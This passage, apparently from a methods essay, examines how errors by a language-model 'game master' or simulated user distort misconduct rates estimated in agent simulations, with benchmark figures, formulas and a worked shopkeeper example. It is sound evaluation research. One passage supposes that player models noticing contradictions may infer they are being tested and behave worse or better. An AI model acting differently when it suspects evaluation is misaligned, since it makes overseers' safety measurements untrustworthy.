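Before a study starts, a researcher can measure the game master's errors by running it in a small world whose rules are in code. A program computes the correct next state for each action, and any difference between that state and the game master's version is an error. This gives a cleaner measurement than auditing existing logs, where the auditor often has to infer from prose what should have happened.

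Suppose Ben's till holds 6 coins at closing time, and the rules take 1 coin of rent every morning. The next morning Ana pays 6 coins for a lantern. The program puts 11 coins in the till. A game master that puts 12 there has added Ana's payment but not subtracted the rent.

### GPT-4 on 31 text games

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) built a test of this sort called ByteSized32-State-Prediction. They started from human-written text games, each about one piece of science or common sense, such as mixing paint, and changed the code to save the complete state at every step. In each of 31 games, they followed a winning route and recorded every valid move at most one step away from it, for a total of 76,369 transitions. For each test item, the model receives the rules, the current state and the player's action, and must write the next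 state exactly.

They separated action-driven changes from environment-driven ones. When a player turns on the tap over a sink, the tap being on is an action-driven change. The cup below then fills with water because of the world's own rules, which is an environment-driven change.

The test of GPT-4 used 2,954 of the transitions, with up to ten per verb that changed the state and up to ten that did not. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on the transitions that changed the state.

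| What GPT-4 had to predict | Best result in any setting | With rules written by people | With no rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole transition | 59.9% | 59.9% | 54.1% |
| Action-driven change only | 77.1% | 77.1% | 70.8% |
| Environment-driven change only | 49.7% | 38.6% | 24.4% |

In the last two columns, GPT-4 wrote out the full state. Without the rules, it lost only about 6 points on action-driven changes, presumably because it could guess what opening or taking something does. It lost more than a third of its score on environment-driven changes, which are harder to guess. When it had to predict both together, it tended to focus on the action and miss things that should have changed by themselves, like the rent. Its other errors were mostly in properties that required arithmetic, common sense or science, such as temperature.

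Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with people, who scored 80% to GPT-4's 49%. They sampled 20 transitions from each of the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst at action-driven changes, aiming for ten that GPT-4 had got right and ten it had got wrong. GPT-4's score of about half is therefore a result of the sampling. The four people had co-written the paper, so they knew the task well. The comparison shows that people can solve many of the items GPT-4 failed, but it doesn't measure the gap between people and GPT-4 on the full test.

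### Later results

In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same data. They first trained it on answers from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on how well the predicted state matched the correct one. Its accuracy on items that changed the state rose from 0.08% to 24.21% after the first stage and 33.80% after the second. Its overall accuracy was 63.24%, close to the 64.76% they report for GPT-4.

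The overall figures make both models look better than they were. The published scores imply that nothing changed in about 59% of the items, so a program that merely copied the old state would score about 59%. On the items where something did change, GPT-4 was well ahead, at 51.60%. (That is lower than 59.9% because it comes from a setting in which the model writes only the differences between the old state and the new one.)

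No model from 2026 seems to have a published score on this dataset. The survey *World Models* (2026) still quotes the 59.9%, but that score comes from a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and is weak evidence of how well current game masters perform.

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on newer models, which had to predict a text environment's next reply word for word. After seeing three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 77% of the time in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 73% in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. GPT-5 scored 67% and 49%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 40,000 recorded runs from each environment, scored above 98% in both. Part of that gap is probably due to wording, since a reply that describes the right state in other words counts as wrong.

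*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wording problem by using grids of numbers. The model reads a starting grid of about 250 cells, the rules and a list of events, such as sliding pieces until they hit an obstacle. It then gives the final value of every cell in a single reply. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole grid right 95% of the time after one event, 45% after 16 and 13% after 64. Current models can therefore be good at single steps and still get the final state wrong after a long series.

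### RPGBench

A game master also has to decide which events happen every round. *RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 125 role-playing games with explicit mechanics. Each game has numerical variables, such as how far a character trusts the player, and a list of events. Each event has a start condition, a success condition, and effects on the variables that depend on whether it succeeds.

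In every round the model lists the events that take place, narrates them, offers the player three actions and writes out the updated variables. A simulated player picks an action at random. A program then checks for two errors:

- An event condition error occurs when an event starts although its condition is not met, or when its success or failure doesn't match the current state.
- A variable update error occurs when the variables don't change as the event's effects require.

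The main score is the share of rounds without either error:

$$\text{MEC} = \frac{\text{rounds with no errors}}{\text{all rounds}}$$

Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge factual consistency by comparing the narration with a list of facts about the main character. The score is the number of facts the narration agreed with, divided by the number it agreed with or contradicted. These are the results for five of the eight models over ten rounds.

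| Model | Rounds without error | Event condition errors, per event | Variables wrongly updated | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Exp | 0.765 | 0.094 | 0.034 | 0.885 |
| GPT-4o | 0.693 | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.902 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.554 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.968 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.277 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.984 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.113 | 0.062 | 0.308 | 0.991 |

Even the best model made an error in almost a quarter of its rounds. Among these five, the ranking by factual consistency is the exact reverse of the ranking by mechanics, although the other three models fit the pattern less closely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest factual consistency of all eight and the fewest error-free rounds. This is possible because the two scores measure different things. A narrator can describe Batman faithfully for ten rounds while getting every trust score wrong. The judge's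 scores were also doubtful. On 20 simulations that people rated too, their correlation with the human ratings was only 0.13, compared with 0.71 between the human raters, although the people answered a slightly different question.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored low because of errors in updating variables. It had the lowest rate of event condition errors but the highest rate of variable update errors, so it usually judged correctly whether an event could happen and then recorded the consequences badly. Such a model might still work well in a scenario where code tracks the variables. A qualification test should therefore report each kind of error separately.

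When Yu and colleagues ran GPT-4o for 25 rounds instead of 10, its share of error-free rounds fell from 0.693 to 0.668. If the first ten rounds went equally well in both cases, the later rounds averaged about 0.65, so GPT-4o was only slightly less reliable late in a game than early on. These figures don't measure how many whole games were free of errors.

### How errors add up over a run

Wang and colleagues wrote that, because errors accumulate, their 59.9% single-step accuracy would fall to an average of $0.599^{10}$, or less than 1%, after ten steps. They calculated this figure without testing it, since every item in the dataset starts from the correct previous state and the model never has to continue from its own prediction. *World Models* repeats the figure as if it were a finding about GPT-4.

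The general version is useful all the same. Let $q$ be the probability that the game master makes an error on a given turn. If errors are independent and $q$ stays the same, the probability of at least one error in $T$ turns is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^T$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, this is $1 - 0.605$, or about 39%, so a game master that is right on 99% of turns would make at least one error in roughly two out of five runs. To keep the share of affected 50-turn runs below 5%, $q$ has to be at most about 0.001.

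Wang and colleagues' calculation assumes that every step changes the state, that errors are independent, and that the simulation never recovers from one.

Many turns in a simulation change nothing important, as when Ana asks whether the lantern needs oil. Including such turns would hardly have helped GPT-4. In the setting that produced the 59.9%, it was right on only 63.5% of the transitions where nothing should have changed, so its chance of getting through five steps of each kind without an error would still be less than 1%. These turns make more difference for a game master that handles them reliably. If it is right on 60% of the turns that change the world and 99% of the others, and three turns out of ten change something, it has about a 20% chance of getting through all ten without an error.

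Independence often fails because some scenarios are harder than others. As an extreme case, a game master might make no errors in 60% of scenarios and an error on every turn in the rest. Its average accuracy per turn is 60%, and 60% of its runs contain no error however long they are. More generally, if $q$ varies between scenarios and errors are independent within each one,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-q)^T\big] \ge \big(1-\mathbb{E}[q]\big)^T$$

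so putting the average error rate into the formula overstates the share of runs with an error.

The formula fits some published results but gives far too low a figure for others. In *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026), a small model predicted 98.09% of observations correctly and 86.9% of complete eight-step traces, for which the formula gives 85.7%. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Grid-Bench, the formula gives 46% after 16 events, where the model scored 45%, but 5% after 64, where the model scored 13%. Claude 5 Sonnet got 71% of grids right after one event, so the formula gives less than 1% after 16, but the model scored 32%. The long lists also contain some very simple events, which partly explains the difference, but success varied widely between types of rule as well.

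The formula can be wrong in the other direction if the game master gets worse as the log grows. GPT-4o declined only slightly in RPGBench, which suggests that this effect can be small, at least over 25 rounds.

As for recovery, the formula gives the probability that a run contains an error at some point, which is different from the probability that the state is wrong at the end. Suppose the game master wrongly puts the lantern back on Ben's shelf, and two turns later it writes that Ana carries the lantern out of the shop. The state is right again. If a wrong state becomes right with probability $r$ on each turn, the probability $c_t$ that the state is correct after turn $t$ follows

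$$c_{t+1} = (1-q)\,c_t + r\,(1-c_t)$$

and settles at $r/(q+r)$. With GPT-4's $q$ of 0.401 and an $r$ of only 0.1, about 20% of states would be correct after ten steps, instead of less than 1%.

It is unclear how often real game masters recover from a false fact, but one experiment suggests that they may rarely do so. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, inserted a false loss of $5,000 a week into the state of a simulated company. One of their models used each state it predicted as the input for its next prediction. The false fact lowered that model's accuracy by 8 points on a 100-point scale after one step and by 12 after ten. Another model predicted the changes for all the steps in one reply and lost less than 2 points on average, partly because of extra training. A game master can't use that method, because the players'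 later actions aren't known in advance. Recovery also helps a study of conduct less than it helps a forecast, because Ana may already have accused Ben of fraud before the game master recovers.

### Building a test for one's own scenario

None of these published scores gives $q$ for Ben's shop. To measure it, the researcher writes a small coded version of the shop that includes what the property depends on: coins, who has the lantern, whether the back door is bolted, when the till locks and when rent falls due. *ByteSized32Refactored* (2025) provides reusable code for building such a version, with objects, containers and characters kept separate from the rules of any one game.

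The coded world needs checking too. For RPGBench, Yu and colleagues had five language models write 100 games each, and the best model produced only 49 valid ones. A program checked each game by starting from the opening state and trying every available event in every state it could reach, up to ten million states. It accepted the game only if every event could happen and the game could end in both success and failure. A researcher can use the same search to confirm that nobody in the shop can end up with negative coins.

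The attempted actions should include ordinary ones and impossible ones, such as Ana paying 12 coins when she has 10. The test should also include turns on which nothing should change and turns on which something should change by itself. The researcher should report accuracy for each of these four groups and compare it with the accuracy of a program that always copies the old state. If an action has several permitted outcomes, the checking program has to compute all of them and accept any one. Alternatively, it can choose the outcome at random and give it to the game master.

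The game master should run with the same model, prompt, memory and sampling settings as in the study, because small differences can change how often it makes errors. When Yu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's sampling temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, from 0.2 to 0.5, its share of error-free rounds fell from 0.693 to 0.629. The game master should also write narration, because that is what the players will read. A person or a separate model then extracts the state from the narration, and the researcher checks a sample of the extractions by hand so that extraction mistakes don't count as game-master errors.

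The test is worth running in two ways. If the program restores the correct state before every turn, earlier mistakes don't affect the estimate of $q$. If the game master continues from its own narration, the test also covers its memory, and the researcher can record when the first error occurs and whether the state recovers. The second version is closer to a real run, but it estimates $q$ poorly because one early mistake can cause errors in many later turns.

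Showing that a game master's error rate is very low requires a large test. If $n$ independent turns contain no errors, the per-turn error rate $q$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that $q$ is below 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free turns, and more if many of them are near-copies of each other.

If anyone has trained or tuned the game master on the scenario, some test items should differ from the training material. *SerenAI* (Babayev, Sinitsa and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a new environment, combining familiar rules in a new order, or changing one precondition so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Babayev and colleagues work for a company and report only preliminary results on its own system, but the proposals are sensible. In the shop, changing a precondition could mean leaving the back door unbolted in a scene where it has always been bolted.

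### Why a pass may not carry over

A game master can pass a test in one world because it has learned that world's patterns, so choosing a model by that test may favor one that does worse elsewhere. *StateCraft* (2026) reports a small model that predicted 86% of next states correctly in the domain its developers had tuned it on, but only 18% on unfamiliar games and none on unfamiliar operations. The same model without tuning, given a few examples in its prompt, got 48% right in the original domain, 83% on the games and 100% on the operations.

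Players in a simulation also phrase their actions differently from test items, and phrasing can affect how well a model applies the rules. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as referees for a tabletop horror game. Each model had to decide whether an action was risky enough to require a dice roll. When the player described the action plainly ("I try to climb the wall"), the models were wrong 3.63% of the time on average. When the player added a plausible but irrelevant reason, such as the bricks having rough edges, they were wrong 17.05% of the time. GPT-5.4's error rate rose from 8.33% to 43.14%. Almost all the errors let the player succeed without a roll.

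A test made of plain commands would have missed most of this. The failure rate also depended on which model wrote the test items. The models failed on 17.00% of the items Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote and 2.11% of those GPT-5.4 wrote, partly because the two invented scenarios of different difficulty. A researcher should have the study's own player models write the attempted actions, since the game master will rule on actions phrased by those models.

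The largest difference is that a coded world covers only what its author thought of. The states in Wang and colleagues' games contained about ten objects on average, and players chose from a set of valid actions. In open-ended narration, Ana may offer Ben a song for the lantern, or ask him to keep it for her until Friday. A coded world has no correct next state for either unless its author wrote one. The results in *From Word to World* are consistent with this. Agents carried out tasks inside a trained model's version of an environment, and the researchers then replayed their actions in the real one. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents working directly in the real environment. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with a much wider range of products and searches, the figure was 67%.

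A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. If the game master loses track of coins in a shop with six variables, it will probably do no better with sixty, unless code tracks the coins instead. If it passes, the measured $q$ is best treated as optimistic. The researcher can check it by running a few pilot simulations with the real players and comparing the game master's error rate on turns the coded rules cover with its rate in the test. If the pilot rate is clearly higher, it is the better rate for planning the study.

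## How game-master errors distort an estimated violation rate

The per-turn error rate $q$ doesn't determine how far off the estimated violation rate is, because only some errors change the verdict on a run. An experiment in which the game master makes no errors is a useful baseline for seeing how large the distortion can be.

### What a clean experiment guarantees

Suppose a researcher runs Ben's shop $n$ times with the same scenario, models and settings, and no run affects another. The number $X$ of runs that break the delivery property then follows a binomial distribution, and the estimated violation rate is $\hat{p} = X/n$.

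Two standard results describe how far $\hat{p}$ may be from the true probability $p$. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, applies once the runs are finished. If $x$ runs broke the property, the ends of the 95% interval are the rates $p_L$ and $p_U$ for which

$$P(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

If the true rate were below $p_L$, seeing $x$ or more violations would be very unlikely, and if it were above $p_U$, seeing $x$ or fewer would be. (If $x = 0$ the lower end is 0, and if $x = n$ the upper end is 1.) Intervals built this way contain $p$ in at least 95% of studies of any size, but they are wide when the study is small. In the corruption study described in the first section, GPT-5 mini's seven failures in eight runs give an interval from 47% to almost 100%.

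Hoeffding's inequality is more useful beforehand, when the researcher has to choose $n$. It limits the probability that the estimate misses by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$P(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

If the researcher accepts a probability $\delta$ of missing by that much, solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 737.8, so 738 runs are enough. The formula is conservative because it holds for every value of $p$, but a margin of five percentage points is wide for rare misconduct. If the true rate is 5%, any estimate between 0 and 10% falls within it. Reducing the margin to one percentage point with the same $\delta$ requires 18,445 runs.

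Both results concern the probability that a run of this simulation ends with a recorded violation. The game master is part of the simulation, so that probability includes the effect of its errors. These errors also won't make the data look odd, because runs with errors are still independent and still either record a violation or don't. Violation counts therefore vary from batch to batch as the binomial distribution predicts.

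The Schelling experiment from the first section was close to the clean case. Blando and colleagues used MultiVeStA to estimate the average share of agents who were happy with their neighbours at each of 60 steps, with 95% confidence intervals at most 0.1 wide. Twenty runs were enough for both the original model and the version in which a language model classified one agent's neighbours. Those runs took about 2 seconds in total for the original and 8,917 seconds for the other version, because each of its runs made 61 calls to the language model at roughly 7.3 seconds each.

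The environment in that experiment remained ordinary code. The language model could only add to two counters, one for similar neighbours and one for different ones. Code then determined whether the agent was happy, moved it if it wasn't, and kept track of the grid. The language model could misjudge a neighbour, but it couldn't corrupt the record of agents' positions. A study with a game master lacks this protection for anything the game master narrates freely.

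Twenty runs probably won't be enough to estimate a violation rate. Each of Blando and colleagues' runs produced an average over about 320 agents, which varies little from run to run, but a verdict on Ben is a single yes or no. If the violation rate is near 50%, getting an interval 0.1 wide takes about 385 runs, which would take two days at the speed of their language-model version. A game master would usually make this slower because it needs several calls per turn.

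It is unsurprising that the language model left the dynamics unchanged, because one agent's happiness moves the overall share by only 0.3 percentage points. A mistake that affected only that agent would barely have changed the overall share.

### The contaminated rate

Let $t$ be the violation rate that the same players would have under a sound game master. Let $a$ be the probability that a run which would have been free of violations records one anyway, because of a game-master error. Let $b$ be the probability that a run which would have contained a violation records none. A run is recorded as a violation either because it would have contained one and no error masked it, or because it would have been clean and an error created one. Adding the two probabilities gives

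$$p = t(1-b) + (1-t)a$$

Suppose that Ben would really cheat in 5% of runs, that $a = 0.08$, and that $b = 0.20$. Then $p = 0.04 + 0.076 = 0.116$. In 200 runs, the researcher should expect to record about 23 violations, although Ben would really cheat in only about 10.

| With a sound game master, Ben would have | Violation recorded | No violation recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 8 | 2 | 10 |
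| Delivered | 15 | 175 | 190 |
| Total | 23 | 177 | 200 |

The log contains 23 violations, and the exact 95% interval for the violation rate runs from about 7% to 17%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. About two thirds of the recorded violations are spurious.

Even a game master that rarely makes errors can produce an $a$ of 0.08. As the last section showed, one that is right on 99% of turns makes at least one error in about 39% of 50-turn runs. If one in five of those runs ends up with a false violation, $a$ is about 0.08.

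Although $b$ is more than twice $a$ here, masked violations matter much less, because only 10 runs had a violation to mask. The bias is

$$p - t = (1-t)a - tb$$

and when misconduct is rare the first term dominates. With these values of $a$ and $b$, the estimate is too high whenever $t$ is below about 29% and too low above it. If Ben cheated in half of all runs, for example, the log would show 44%.

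The two kinds of error can also cancel out. With $t = 0.05$ and $b = 0.20$, an $a$ of about 0.01 gives an estimate of 5%, which is correct only by luck. About two of the ten recorded frauds would be spurious, and two real ones would be missing, so anyone who read those ten logs to learn why sellers cheat would be misled.

Running more simulations doesn't correct the estimate, because the interval narrows around 11.6% rather than the true rate of 5%. The interval is about 10–13% with 2,000 runs and about 11–12% with 20,000. A small study is more likely to produce an interval that contains the true rate, but only because the interval is so wide. For example, two violations in 20 runs give an interval from about 1% to 32%. The 738 runs given by Hoeffding's inequality would keep the estimate within five points of 11.6% with 95% confidence, but the true rate is more than five points away.

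### How an error reaches the count

In the simplest case, the error adds false evidence to the log without changing how the players behave. For example, the game master might mistakenly put the lantern back on Ben's shelf on the last turn. Such an error can also hide misconduct, if the game master writes that Ben hands over a lantern he tried to keep.

Other errors change what the players do. The game master may create an opportunity that the scenario rules out. Suppose the study also counts theft, and the till should lock automatically at the closing bell. After the bell, the game master tells Ana that the till is open and Ben is in the back room, and she takes 4 coins. Ana's choice to steal is evidence about her model, but the run doesn't belong in the theft rate for a shop with a locked till. The game master can also remove an opportunity that the scenario allows. If it omits Ben's second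 lantern, he has no chance to sell that lantern and then fail to hand it over.

When the game master omits a consequence, the estimated violation rate can rise or fall. Suppose a buyer cheated by Ben should complain to other customers. If the game master omits the complaint, Ben's trade doesn't suffer and he has more reason to cheat again. But if it fails to charge his rent, Ben needs less money and may stay honest in a run where he would otherwise have cheated.

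Players may also react to the contradiction. When Ana reads that her lantern is on the shelf, she might pick it up and leave without a word. She would be taking her own property, but a monitor that relies on the narration would record a theft. Or she might accuse Ben, who then refuses to deliver the next thing she buys. That refusal is a real violation by Ben's model, but the quarrel wouldn't have happened without the game master's error.

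Finally, a player that notices the world contradicting itself may infer that the world isn't real. It could then behave worse, on the grounds that nobody can be hurt, or better, because it suspects that someone is testing it. I see no good reason to assume either direction in general. A researcher can search the players' replies for remarks about simulations and tests, but a model may not write down its suspicions.

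When a game-master error changed only the record, a reviewer can often determine the correct verdict from the attempted actions. But once the error has changed a player's behaviour, rereading the log can't show what the verdict would have been without it.

### Safety tests with simulated tools

Some evidence on the size of these effects comes from safety tests in which a language model simulates an agent's tools. When the agent tries to send an email or move money, the model replies in place of a real mail server or bank. This is close to what a game master does, though the actions in these tests are more uniform.

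Ruan and colleagues pioneered this approach in 2024 with ToolEmu, which used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools across 144 test cases. A test took about 15 minutes, compared with the 8 hours needed to set up a real sandbox. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified to be genuine real-world risks.

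That survey calls the remaining 31.2% a "false positive rate", which is a mistake. A false positive rate is the share of sound runs that a test wrongly flags, which is $a$ in the formula above. The 31.2% is a share of the flagged cases:

$$\frac{(1-t)a}{p} = 0.312$$

The share of recorded violations that are spurious can be very different from $a$. In Ben's shop that share is about 65%, while $a$ is only 8%. In ToolEmu, the safest agent tested failed 23.9% of the time, according to the same survey. If 31.2% of its failures were also invalid, and ToolEmu missed no real failures, then 7.5% of all runs were wrongly flagged and 16.4% were real failures. Dividing the wrongly flagged runs by the runs with no real failure gives a rough estimate for $a$ of $0.075/0.836$, or about 9%. Some of that 9% may come from evaluator errors rather than simulator errors, since a reviewer can reject a failure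 either because the tool behaved unrealistically or because the agent did nothing risky.

*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) simulated the people as well as the tools. The researchers ran about 8,700 episodes across 132 scenarios, such as a patient asking a medical assistant for a prescription. In the main comparison, each model's overall risk ratio, the share of episodes with at least one kind of unsafe behaviour, was between 0.49 and 0.71. The researchers checked 100 random episodes by hand. Of those with simulated tools, 94% had no critical errors in the tools' replies, and of those with simulated users, 92% were believable.

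A critical error in 6% of episodes can't explain a risk ratio of 0.49 or more, but the same error rate would be a serious problem when estimating rarer misconduct. If half of those errors made a safe agent look unsafe, $a$ would be about 0.03, and an agent that actually misbehaved in 1% of episodes would appear to do so in 4%. The 6% also excludes errors that the reviewers considered minor, and a forgotten detail may look minor but still change what the agent does next.

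GPT-4o played the users, simulated the tools and judged the results, so it could have missed its own mistakes. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash as both user and judge and found similar trends. This is reassuring about the user and judge roles, but less so about the simulated tools.

### Errors by simulated users and environments

Newer evidence comes mostly from tests of customer-service agents. In τ-bench and its successors, a language model plays a customer with private instructions, for example to change a flight but refuse any extra charge. The agent under test talks to the customer and uses tools, and a program checks the result. If the simulated customer stops following its instructions, a capable agent can fail because of the customer's error, which is equivalent to a spurious violation.

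Measured error rates for simulated customers vary widely. *AURA* (2025) reports that the customer, played by GPT-4o, departed from its instructions in 11 of 50 airline conversations. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), two annotators reviewed each conversation and found customer errors in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones, but only 16% of those in a newly designed telecom domain. Critical errors, which prevented the agent from solving the task, occurred in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in the same family, reports critical errors in 4 of 194 conversations, about 2%.

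*AppWorld-UL* (2026) gives an even lower figure of 1.3% (4 wrong replies out of 312), but this is a rate per reply. If errors were independent, about 12% of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one.

How often a simulator makes errors depends heavily on how well it is built. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) compares two ways of prompting the same model to play the user. Of 500 workflows, 137 failed with the baseline method and 34 with the improved one. The assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time, so the simulated user caused almost all the failures. In half of the baseline errors, the user drifted from its goal, for example by skipping a step, and nearly every failed conversation also ended too early. Omissions and early endings were also the most common reasons for repeating a conversation in *From Conversation to Query Execution*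 (2025), a test of agents that look up medical records.

In these cases the simulator makes the agent look worse, but *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) shows that it can also make a flawed test look like a fair success. Across 375 tasks, GPT-5.5 was always the agent, while seven different models played the customer. The customer had broken its instructions in 24.4% of the episodes where the agent succeeded, most commonly by volunteering information that the agent was supposed to ask for. For example, one customer opened a telecom conversation by giving a name and phone number.

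Over-talkative simulated customers lowered the agent's success rate by only 4 points on average. Departures from the customer's goal were much rarer but lowered it by about 52 points. A count of the simulator's errors is therefore a poor guide to the bias unless the researcher also checks how each kind of error affects the verdict. Even among successful episodes, agents with over-talkative customers made about one fewer tool call on average, so they passed an easier test than the one the designers had written.

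Some of the simulated customers' errors closely resemble a game master's. One customer said it was turning off airplane mode but made no tool call, so its phone stayed in airplane mode. Another said a picture message had gone through, although the last check had failed. Jain and Sandhu used a language model to grade the customers, and it missed some of these errors. The customer failed to take a required action in 54 telecom conversations, and the grader passed 23 of those conversations on every criterion.

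*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that simulate the environment. The models received the current state and the code of the tool the agent had called, and had to predict both the tool's reply and the new state. When nothing should have changed, all seven models got the state right 97–100% of the time. When three to six things had to change, DeepSeek-V3.2 got the reply right in 76.5% of cases and the state in 8.5%. The state had to match exactly, a harsh standard, and the models ran without extended reasoning. The gap is still worrying because an agent can receive a correct reply while the stored state goes wrong, and a check at the end of the run may then record the error as the agent's.

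A simulator that follows its instructions may still not behave like a person, which is a separate problem from game-master errors. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, varied less, and complained less when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent was responsible for task failures in 48.9% of cases with simulated users and 24.5% with people. Removing every error from Ben's shop would give the researcher the right rate for the simulated shop, but the rate for real shopkeepers could still be different.

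### Comparisons between player models

Researchers often care less about one violation rate than about which of two models cheats more. It's tempting to assume that the game master's errors affect both models equally and drop out of the comparison. If $a$ and $b$ really are the same for both players,

$$p_1 - p_2 = (1-a-b)(t_1 - t_2)$$

The estimated rates then rank the models correctly as long as $a + b$ is below 1, but the difference between the models shrinks. With the values from Ben's shop, true rates of 5% and 15% become estimates of 11.6% and 18.8%, so a model that cheats three times as often as another appears to cheat about 1.6 times as often.

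However, $a$ and $b$ can differ between players, because a player's style affects how often the game master goes wrong, as the *Call of Cthulhu* test showed. A player that keeps the conversation going longer also gives the game master more turns to make an error.

Suppose a terse seller cheats in 8% of runs and provokes few game-master errors, so that $a = 0.02$. A talkative seller cheats in only 5% of runs but provokes more errors, so that $a = 0.08$. If $b = 0.20$ for both, the logged violation rates are 8.2% for the terse seller and 11.6% for the talkative one. The more honest model looks worse, and with enough runs this incorrect ranking would be statistically significant.

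*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako et al., 2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports a case that looks much like this. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned a cause to each failed trial. These are the results for two agents on the retail tasks, with 342 trials each.

| Agent | Passed | Failed because of the agent | Failed because of the simulated customer | Failed because of the test itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 279 | 23 | 36 | 4 |
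| Qwen3.5-397B | 291 | 29 | 16 | 6 |

Qwen3.5 passed more trials, but GLM-5.2 caused fewer failures as the agent. GLM-5.2 scored lower because the simulated customer caused more than twice as many failures in its trials. The failures caused by the agents themselves differ by only six trials, which could easily be chance, and a model judge assigned the causes. GLM-5.2 also played the customer, so it was talking to a copy of itself in its own trials, but it is unclear whether that contributed. In the airline and telecom tasks, the customer caused at most five failures for either agent, so the problem was largely confined to one set of tasks.

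The choice of simulator can also change a score by more than the differences researchers usually want to detect. In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, the same GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on retail tasks 59% of the time when GPT-5.4-mini played the customer and 89% when Gemini 3.5 Flash did. Two studies that test different player models with different game masters can't be compared on their violation rates alone.

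Checking whether the simulation seems realistic won't reliably reveal such a bias. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found that simulated users who sounded human did not necessarily reproduce the agent's success rate with real people. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, instructed a simulated user to favour one agent by excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work. This bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three existing sets of quality measures for simulated users detected it.

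The same team built new measures that did detect the favouritism and the nine other faults they had planted. They developed the measures with those faults in mind, so a bias that nobody planted might be harder to find. To compare two sellers in Ben's shop, a researcher should estimate $a$ and $b$ separately for each seller, using runs in which that seller's model wrote the attempted actions.

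## Correcting the estimate and reporting its uncertainty

Suppose a researcher has 200 runs of Ben's shop. The checks found at least one game-master error in 80 runs (the faulty runs) and none in the other 120 (the clean runs). The delivery monitor recorded 19 violations in the faulty runs and 4 in the clean ones, so the raw violation rate is 23 out of 200, or 11.5%. The researcher has to decide what to do with the faulty runs.

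### Five treatments of a faulty run

| Treatment | What the result estimates | Result in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the run as it is | How often logs from this game master contain a violation | 23 of 200, or 11.5% |
| Discard it | The violation rate in runs where the checks found no error | 4 of 120, or 3.3% |
| Cut it at the first error | How often a violation comes before any error | Depends on when the errors occurred |
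| Relabel it after tracing the error | The violation rate once reviewers have corrected the record | Depends on how many runs they can settle |
| Resume it from the last sound state | The violation rate when somebody repairs each detected error | Requires new model calls |

Keeping a faulty run is reasonable if the error could not have affected the verdict, for example if the lantern changed colour. Otherwise, keeping the run means the result still includes violations caused by the game master, which the researcher wants to remove.

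#### Discarding

Discarding runs with game-master errors biases the estimate if the game master makes more errors in the kind of run where players misbehave. Suppose half the runs are quiet and half involve a long argument about the price. Ben cheats in 1% of the quiet runs and 9% of the arguments, so the true rate is 5%. The game master makes an error in 20% of the quiet runs and 60% of the arguments. If there were 100 runs of each kind, 80 quiet runs and 40 arguments would remain, with about 4.4 violations between them. The estimate would fall to 3.7%, and a larger study would have the same bias.

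Simulator failures depend on what agents do. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), a study that trained agents on simulated tools, attributes 28.3% of 4,244 discarded runs to simulator failure, a category that includes timeouts caused by an agent making too many simulated calls in one step. Discarding those runs removes a particular kind of agent behaviour from the data.

Rerunning a faulty simulation until it has no faults has the same effect, but is easier to overlook because the final table still contains 200 runs. *From Conversation to Query Execution*, which tests medical-record agents, reran simulations when the simulated user made a mistake. A study that does this should report how many runs it replaced.

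A worse method is to discard a faulty run only if its verdict is bad. Kantharuban and Mueller calculate an adjusted success rate by removing failures that the user or the environment caused, which raises the success rate with human users from 0.61 to 0.75. But the adjustment keeps any successes that a user's mistake made easier. In Ben's shop, removing the 19 faulty runs with a recorded violation and keeping the other 61 faulty runs would give a violation rate of 4 out of 181, or 2.2%. Any rule for handling faulty runs has to treat those with and without violations alike.

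#### Cutting

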